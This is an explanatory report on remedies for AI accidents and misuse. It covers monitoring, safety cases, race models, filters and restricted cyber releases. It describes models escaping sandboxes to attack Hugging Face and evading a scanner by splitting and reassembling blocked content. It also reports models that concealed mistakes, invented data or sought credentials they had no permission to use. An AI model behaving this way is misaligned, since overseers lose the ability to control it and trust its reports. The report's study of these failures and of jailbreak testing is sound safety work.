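Several layers of protection are better than one, though perhaps by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a sandbox let through one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor independently missed one escape in 100, both would fail in only one attempt in 10,000. But the failures may be related, because a model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be skilled at hiding from a monitor. OpenAI's two escapes suggest that the layers can still help. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack,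 whereas a monitor caught the September escape, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider.

Containment also becomes harder as a model becomes useful. OpenAI's employees want models that can read the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI therefore relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

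### Monitoring and stopping

Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that testing missed. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. For example, OpenAI's long-running model got past an automated scanner by splitting up something the scanner would have blocked and reassembling it later.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers.

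Speed matters because agents can do a lot of damage in minutes. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a severe alert, so a model could keep going for an hour.

By November the company had a central system called Control Room. The Insider reports that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and that a monitor can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. Output can take up to 35 seconds to end because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests to frontier research models stop until it recovers, which is safer than leaving the models running.

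Much of this depends on being able to read a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand such reasoning. OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information without following procedures, and denies dismissing people for raising concerns. But one of its research managers said he fully agreed with their recommendations on reasoning. If the trend continues, monitors will become less reliable as models become more capable of harm.

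A clean monitoring record also covers only the places where monitors are running. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That statement covered only the internal use of one model, and a week before it, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into Hugging Face.

### Reporting incidents

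An incident report lets other developers fix a fault before it harms anyone else, but people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know. Aviation is the usual model for reporting. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that investigations under international aviation rules aim to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, without assigning blame.

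Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected safety incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The company has set itself a deadline of six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, and 12 business days for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

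OpenAI announced the process along with six incidents, in which models concealed mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or moved files to public websites. None of these was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI decides for itself which cases to disclose and when an investigation is complete.

Few governments have a system that could take over this job. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

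### Safety cases

A developer with test results, barriers, monitors and incident reports still has to show that together they make the system safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case, unlike a list of completed checks, has to explain why the checks are enough, so a critic can challenge a particular step in the argument.

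In the simplest safety case, developers argue that the system is incapable of the harm. Shah and colleagues call this an inability case and propose it for misuse, but the same reasoning works for accidents. Developers can no longer rely on this argument as models improve. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level on its scale. It then had to argue that its safeguards would work, which is much harder to show.

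OpenAI's rules previously applied most safeguards at release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The Hugging Face attack showed the weakness of that approach, since the models did the damage in a test, before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed a stricter rule, under which a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

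The following requirements come from The Indian Express and from 卜淑情's detailed account of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Part of the case | What the developer must show or do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Staff and AI agents have reviewed the training data and repaired faulty tasks; the developer tracks whether models recognise tests |
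| Containment | The sandbox and the computers that host it have several layers of protection and undergo constant simulated attack; nobody can alter the records of what agents did |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch known kinds of misaligned action, and the run pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time |
| Review | Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, and the team answers it; each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run |
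| New problems | A plan is ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case |
| Serious incidents | Researchers run experiments to find the cause, warn affected outsiders promptly and publish the findings |

The dissenting report is perhaps the most useful of these, because people who have built an argument have trouble finding its gaps. The monitoring requirement is limited because it covers only known kinds of misaligned action, whereas OpenAI's tests had not anticipated the long-running model's failures.

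The guidelines also apply only to RL training, so a model that satisfies them could still cause accidents when employees or customers use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, partly addresses this because it applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. thezvi did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the field far ahead of where it stood.

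The senior reviewers work for the company whose training run they would be stopping. OpenAI proposed giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and in November it brought in outsiders. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess these claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

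1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The four claims depend on one another. If people couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a record without any known attempts would mean little. A model may also recognize when it is being tested, which would weaken the claim about tests, so the safety case has to rely partly on evidence from training and internal use.

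Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that their access fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

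By December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that every developer prove its safeguards are adequate before any of its models passes a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

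## Whether accident remedies hold when developers compete

Every remedy in the last section takes time or computing power, or makes the developer's models less useful. A developer without rivals could accept these drawbacks and release later, but a developer in a race may lose customers, investors or its lead by doing the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded from the Uber crash that technical improvements "are not sufficient by themselves" under such pressure. Formal models of races between developers show when that is true, and how much of a safety technique's benefit remains under competition.

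### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing more safety therefore makes a team's AI less dangerous but reduces the team's chance of winning.

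A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. The second team can still win if it cuts its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It has two options:

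- If it overtakes the leader, its payoff is about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works safely.
- If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works safely multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival.

The second team holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the second team, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

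| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader's engineers are equally competent in all three rows. What differs is how badly the second team wants to stop them from winning.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include better safety techniques in their model, but these are easy to add. If each unit of safety reduces speed by k units, the score becomes c − ks, and the same steps give s = Δ/(ke). A technique that halves k doubles the leader's safety level, for example from 0.2 to 0.4, so reliability research helps even in a race. If the lead is zero, however, s is also zero unless the technique makes safety possible with no loss of speed.

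### What the teams know about each other

The leader's calculation above requires it to know how close its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, and with 1 as the ceiling in each case, safety levels are as follows:

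- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

Putting numbers for two teams into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
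|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 89% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Whether knowing everyone's capability is worse than knowing only one's own depends on the setting. With maximum enmity, knowing everyone's capability is never safer. With low enmity and a low µ, it can be, because many leaders then learn that their lead is large enough to let them be careful.

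The teams in this race choose once and cannot react to each other, so the result doesn't show that developers should hide their progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

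In that setting secrecy is harmful. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an unspoken agreement to go slowly. The two models differ mainly in whether a company that sees a rival speed up has time to respond. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's game more than a one-shot race. But if one system could decide the race, the final period before that system is built might look more like the earlier model.

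### Spending safety on performance

Developers can also respond to a safety technique by building a more powerful system, a response economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Robert Trager and co-authors, in which each company chooses a point on a safety-performance trade-off (SPT). A technique that makes a system safer at a given level of performance also makes a more powerful system less dangerous than before, and so more tempting to build.

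In an invented example, a company can release a cautious version of its model, which would earn 80 if nothing goes wrong, or an ambitious one, which would earn 100. Either version would earn nothing after a disaster. Before any new technique, the chance of disaster is 10% for the cautious version and 30% for the ambitious one.

| Technique | Expected earnings, cautious | Expected earnings, ambitious | Company's choice | Chance of disaster |
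|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 70 | Cautious | 10% |
| Cuts both risks by half | 76 | 85 | Ambitious | 15% |
| Cuts both risks by four-fifths | 78.4 | 94 | Ambitious | 6% |

The moderate improvement makes the world more dangerous because it is just enough to make the ambitious version worthwhile. The large improvement makes the world safer even though the company also switches to the ambitious version. If competition were fiercer and the cautious version would earn only 60, the company would choose the ambitious version even without an improvement, and the moderate technique would cut the risk from 30% to 15%.

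In the trade-off model, too, safety improvements are oddly most reliable when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. These companies can't trade extra safety for more performance, so any improvement lowers the risk. Companies that have been holding back may respond by taking more risk, so only large improvements are sure to make them safer. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk very unlikely in practice and dependent on restrictive assumptions. It considers a partial or complete loss of the safety benefit more plausible.

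Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reached a similar result for rival states that can either deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may achieve less than expected or even backfire. In the paper's model, close races are not always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, that state may cut corners because it expects to lose otherwise, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it waits.

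*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that competitive pressure can encourage unsafe development. Participants played a simplified race in which they could choose to develop unsafely. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to do so, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices. Because participants in a game have far less to lose than a company or a state, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

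### How much of the benefit survives

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends half of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research, and the rest on serving customers. With this split, the labs take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

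In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. Instead, the labs raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Better techniques are well worth having in this model, but they leave most of the risk in place.

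These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the commercial pressure at whatever strength would make labs choose the assumed pace. If the catastrophe risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition would reproduce that pace. Surveys of AI researchers, as Gan notes, give median risks of 5% to 10%. The surveys don't ask about an 18-month race, so their figures are not directly comparable with Gan's, but readers who find 75% far too high have reason to doubt the size of Gan's effects.

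Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the kind of safety progress also matters. In their game, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low enough, and holding back is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels, firms may do either. Faster progress on the safety threshold favours restraint because firms don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. A measure that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold favours racing. Better alignment research could be an example of the first, and better containment of misaligned models an example of the second, although much real work does both.

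### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, took effect in February 2026. It dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is close to the formula s = Δ/e, in which a developer's lead (Δ) limits its level of safety (s).

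In Gan's model, the three labs would together do best if each spent almost none of its compute on capability research. If one lab unconditionally cut to that level, its rivals would cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if every lab were bound by the same limit. Under Gan's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the market would drop from one in three to roughly one in 80. A company that cares about winning therefore has little reason to pause alone, even though doing so would reduce the risk.

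OpenAI's 11-day pause in September and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are only weak evidence that developers would show restraint in a close race. In Gan's model, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's stake in the outcome, so a lab would lose about 1% by delaying 11 days. That is a small loss compared with another escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Customers would also have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, and a company can lose customers to competitors over faults like these. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a market in which competing firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's profits. The provider, however, might invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of making its model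 safer. A frontier developer is in the provider's position. Markets have even more difficulty pricing harm to outsiders, since the victims may not be anyone's customers.

The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in December would apply to OpenAI's rivals too. If someone enforced them, no company would fall behind its competitors by waiting, so the thresholds would be a remedy for racing between developers as well as for accidents.

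### What each law changes in the developer's sums

| Remedy | What it changes for the developer | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The share of the harm it has to pay for | The reward for arriving first |
| Mandatory audits, as in Illinois's SB 315 | The lowest level of safety that it or a rival can get away with | How fast it may go once it passes |
| Published safety plans and incident reports, as in New York's RAISE Act | What it can hide | Whether its plan is good enough |
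| Fines, as in the EU's AI Act | The price of breaking a rule | Conduct that no rule forbids |
| The White House accord | Its public commitments on internal controls and outside review | Speed, and the cost of breaking its word |

**Liability** can make each lab account for more of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a lab's speed endangers its own future profits and those of its two rivals, but the lab ignores its rivals' losses. If an ideal liability rule made each lab count all three labs' losses, capability research would fall from 50% of compute to about 3%, and the risk from 75% to 33%. This is the most that liability between the labs could achieve in the model. Including harm to the public would strengthen the incentive, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay. Liability is therefore better suited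 to accidents on the scale of the Uber crash, or to near misses, than to the disasters in the race models.

Mandatory audits can be more powerful than they look because they restrict rivals too. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, suppose a law forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.5. A team with a capability lead of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.7 without being overtaken, because its rival can't drop below 0.5. Without the law, at maximum enmity, the leader would have chosen 0.2. Even if the teams were tied, both would have to provide 0.5 instead of zero. If only one team had to obey the law, it would probably lose.

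This result requires auditors who can measure the chance of disaster directly. Real auditors mostly see how much effort a company puts into safety, which is a much weaker basis for a rule. Gan calculated that if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the starting level, the labs would cut customer services, raise capability research to 75% of compute, and still face a 54% risk. If a common rule also set the pace, the risk would be 4%. Much therefore depends on what auditors may inspect and whether they are independent, so laws governing auditors, such as California's, matter alongside laws requiring audits.

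New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Whether this openness helps depends on what becomes public. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can conclude that it has no room for caution. Incident reports mainly reveal failures, and may even reassure a company that its rivals have not found a way to be both fast and safe. However, a report of a model's impressive escape also reveals how capable that model was.

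**Fines** work only if they are large compared with the reward for speed. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for providers of general-purpose models. For a company worth 20 times its annual revenue, that is 0.15% of its value. If a month's head start is worth 2.75% of the company's value, as in Gan's model, the largest fine would cancel the gain from less than two days of it. To cancel the gain from the whole month, the fine would have to exceed half of the company's annual revenue. The European Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which a company with many European customers might fear considerably more than a fine.

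The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan concludes that it could lower the risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Its text raises the possibility that the steps might become law over time, which would stop a company from quietly dropping them but would still let each company choose its own pace.

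A limit on pace would have to come from a government or from the companies acting together, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, though his model does not show that exempting those standards would be harmless.

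## Remedies for misuse: access control, safeguards and deterrence

People who misuse AI want its safeguards to fail, whereas a developer that neglects them under commercial pressure rarely does. Someone who means harm can try again after a refusal, pose as someone else or switch to another company's model. Developers, governments and potential victims therefore put obstacles at several points between the intention and the harm.

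In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a Misuse Chain in which a person obtains the necessary capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and other people then respond. The capabilities usually include more than AI. Someone with an AI-generated design for a toxin still needs ingredients and a way to spread the toxin, so a chemical supplier may be able to stop an attack that an AI developer missed.

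The table follows a hypothetical criminal who wants an AI model's help to break into a hospital's computer network.

| Point in the attempt | Remedy | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal looks for a capable model | Withhold the capability, by not training it into the model or not releasing the model | Developer |
| He applies for access | Vet users | Developer, sometimes with a government |
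| He asks for help | Train the model to refuse; filter requests and answers | Developer |
| He keeps asking | Monitor accounts and suspend suspicious ones | Developer |
| He attacks the hospital | Harden the target by repairing flaws in its software | Hospital and software vendors |
| The hospital discovers the attack | Identify and punish him | Police and courts |

The first four remedies work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone with a copy of its weights can run it without vetting or monitoring, so developers also have to guard the weights against theft. Withholding a capability is hard because models learn many skills together. Shah and colleagues report that removing a dangerous capability from a trained model has so far proved elusive, and that doing so might damage useful abilities too much.

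An early remedy can make a later one more effective. For example, if a developer records who asked for what, the police have a better chance of finding the criminal. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they hardly interfere with honest users.

### Weighing misuse against good use

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some good use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest multiplying two ratios to judge whether a measure is worthwhile:

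- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of good uses) × (harm of an average misuse ÷ value of an average good use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the good uses caught)

The value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of good use. The targetedness ratio measures how well the remedy separates misuse from good use. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the remedy prevents more harm than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. The paper's verbal definition of targetedness inverts the ratio, but its formula, given here, produces this result.

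Limits on capabilities tend to be poorly targeted because they act long before the harm, when the developer knows little about the user's purpose. A criminal and a security consultant might both ask how to attack a particular network. Societies usually deal with deliberate harm later, by limiting the damage and punishing offenders. Anderljung and Hazell think limits on capabilities are more likely to be warranted when later remedies are too weak, the harm is very large, or the limits barely affect good uses.

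The case for restricting access is strong for AI models that can design toxic chemicals. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it listed more than 40,000 within hours. A chemical attack is hard to defend against, and punishment comes too late. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest offering such models only through the owner's servers, with a filter for highly toxic compounds, records of the output, and an approval process for scientists who need the filtered results. However, they think controls on making the chemicals, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably matter more.

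Their case for limiting capabilities is weaker for spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. Such a message can look just like a marketing email, so a filter would block a lot of honest writing. Here they recommend logging suspicious requests, investigating users who make them repeatedly, and helping recipients detect the messages. Protecting recipients can work very well. One study they cite estimated that people would encounter 300 times as many spam emails if companies did not invest in anti-spam technology.

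### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious. A filter flags 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 100 million requests, the results are as follows:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,051 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 100,949 flagged requests, about 0.9%, are malicious. The filter is 950 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a harmless one, but there are almost 100,000 harmless requests for each malicious one.

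The filter can still be useful for blocking. There is about one misuse for every 100,000 good uses, and the share of misuses the filter catches is 950 times the share of good uses it catches. By Anderljung and Hazell's formula, if blocking a request removes all of its harm or value, the filter is worthwhile when an average misuse does more than about 105 times as much harm as an average good use does good. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but help with a rude limerick doesn't.

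Reviewing the flags by hand takes much more work. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each one, finding one malicious request takes almost nine hours. A slower, more accurate filter could reduce this work by checking the flags first and passing on only the most suspicious. It will probably do worse on these requests than on ordinary ones, because the first filter has already misclassified most of them.

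Banning users after a single flag would be a serious mistake, because a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the company instead bans anyone who triggers three flags in 20 requests, a harmless user's chance of a ban over 20 requests is about 1 in 900,000, while someone who sends 20 malicious requests is almost certain to be banned. If 1 user in 100,000 sends 20 malicious requests, about nine in ten banned users are malicious.

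That calculation wrongly assumes that false flags occur at random. A toxicologist or security researcher may trigger the same filter every day because their work resembles misuse. Repeated flags are therefore a good reason to investigate a user, but someone should check who the user is and what the work is for before banning them.

The same filter's flags are also correct much more often in a group that contains more offenders. If 1 in 100 requests from certain accounts is malicious, 91% of the flags on those accounts are correct. This supports a practice that *Path to Astra* (2026) describes among OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI monitors high-risk users across conversations.

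### Tests of filters

A person with no expertise needs more than one forbidden answer to carry out a complex attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that the answers must be reliable, detailed and available for most of the attacker's questions. If a filter let through 5% of malicious questions at random, an attacker who needed eight answers would have about a 1 in 25 billion chance of getting them all on the first try. The main danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

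Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the frontier developer Anthropic, trained one filter to check users' requests and another to check the model's answer as it is written, so that the system can stop an answer partway through. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

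The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. These results are encouraging, but human attackers tested only the prototype.

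In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier type of system over 695,000 test queries. A new filter that reads the answer together with the request had two in 226,000, about half the rate, although two is too few for a reliable comparison. Their final system checks every exchange with a filter that uses little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of attacks. Expert attackers had found some in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the final version may still have one.

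Even a filter that flags so few requests would mostly flag harmless ones if misuse were as rare as in the example above. Of 100 million requests, it would flag about 50,000, and at most 1,000 of those (2%) could be malicious.

### How much AI helps a novice

The value of a filter also depends on how much harm AI makes possible. The best evidence for biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assessors didn't know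 which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

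So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because models and users' skills keep improving.

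AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses. The study had only 57 participants and measured their answers, whereas Hong and colleagues measured physical results.

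The gap between the two studies suggests that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for novices using mid-2025 models. Controls on materials and laboratories therefore remain valuable even if filters fail. Relaxing the filters in response to the laboratory trial would be risky, since newer models may help more and the trial was too small to rule out that the models helped.

### The restricted releases of 2026

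Filters are harder to apply in computer security, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted who could use their strongest models for this work.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release the model generally and needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June it announced the addition of about 150 organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which predicted that many other companies would have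 such models within 6 to 12 months.

In October the company widened access again and divided it into tiers. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each under every set of safeguards. The entries below combine information from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

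| Tier | Who can use it | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| General access | Any customer | Safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request |
| Defense Access | Security teams, and some individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Safeguards intervened in 46 attempts; the other four succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems with the owner's permission | Safeguards stopped none; 34 attempts succeeded |
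| Specialized Access | Selected organisations that test systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | 67.6% success, measured with no safeguards |

The model succeeded about as often under Red Team Access as with no safeguards, so protection against this kind of attack at that tier depends on vetting and monitoring. An impostor who gets approval, or a thief who steals an approved account, would have nearly the full capability. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Red Team users need company verification and a phishing-resistant login. Anthropic also keeps data to look for misuse, with an exception for some organisations, and still blocks certain destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware.

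The head start has been only partly successful. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500. Punto Informatico counts just over 9,300 patches, roughly 7% of the total, though the data cover only some partners and one patch may repair several flaws. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, and in June Anthropic had already identified checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced on-site help for operators of critical infrastructure and free security scans for open-source projects.

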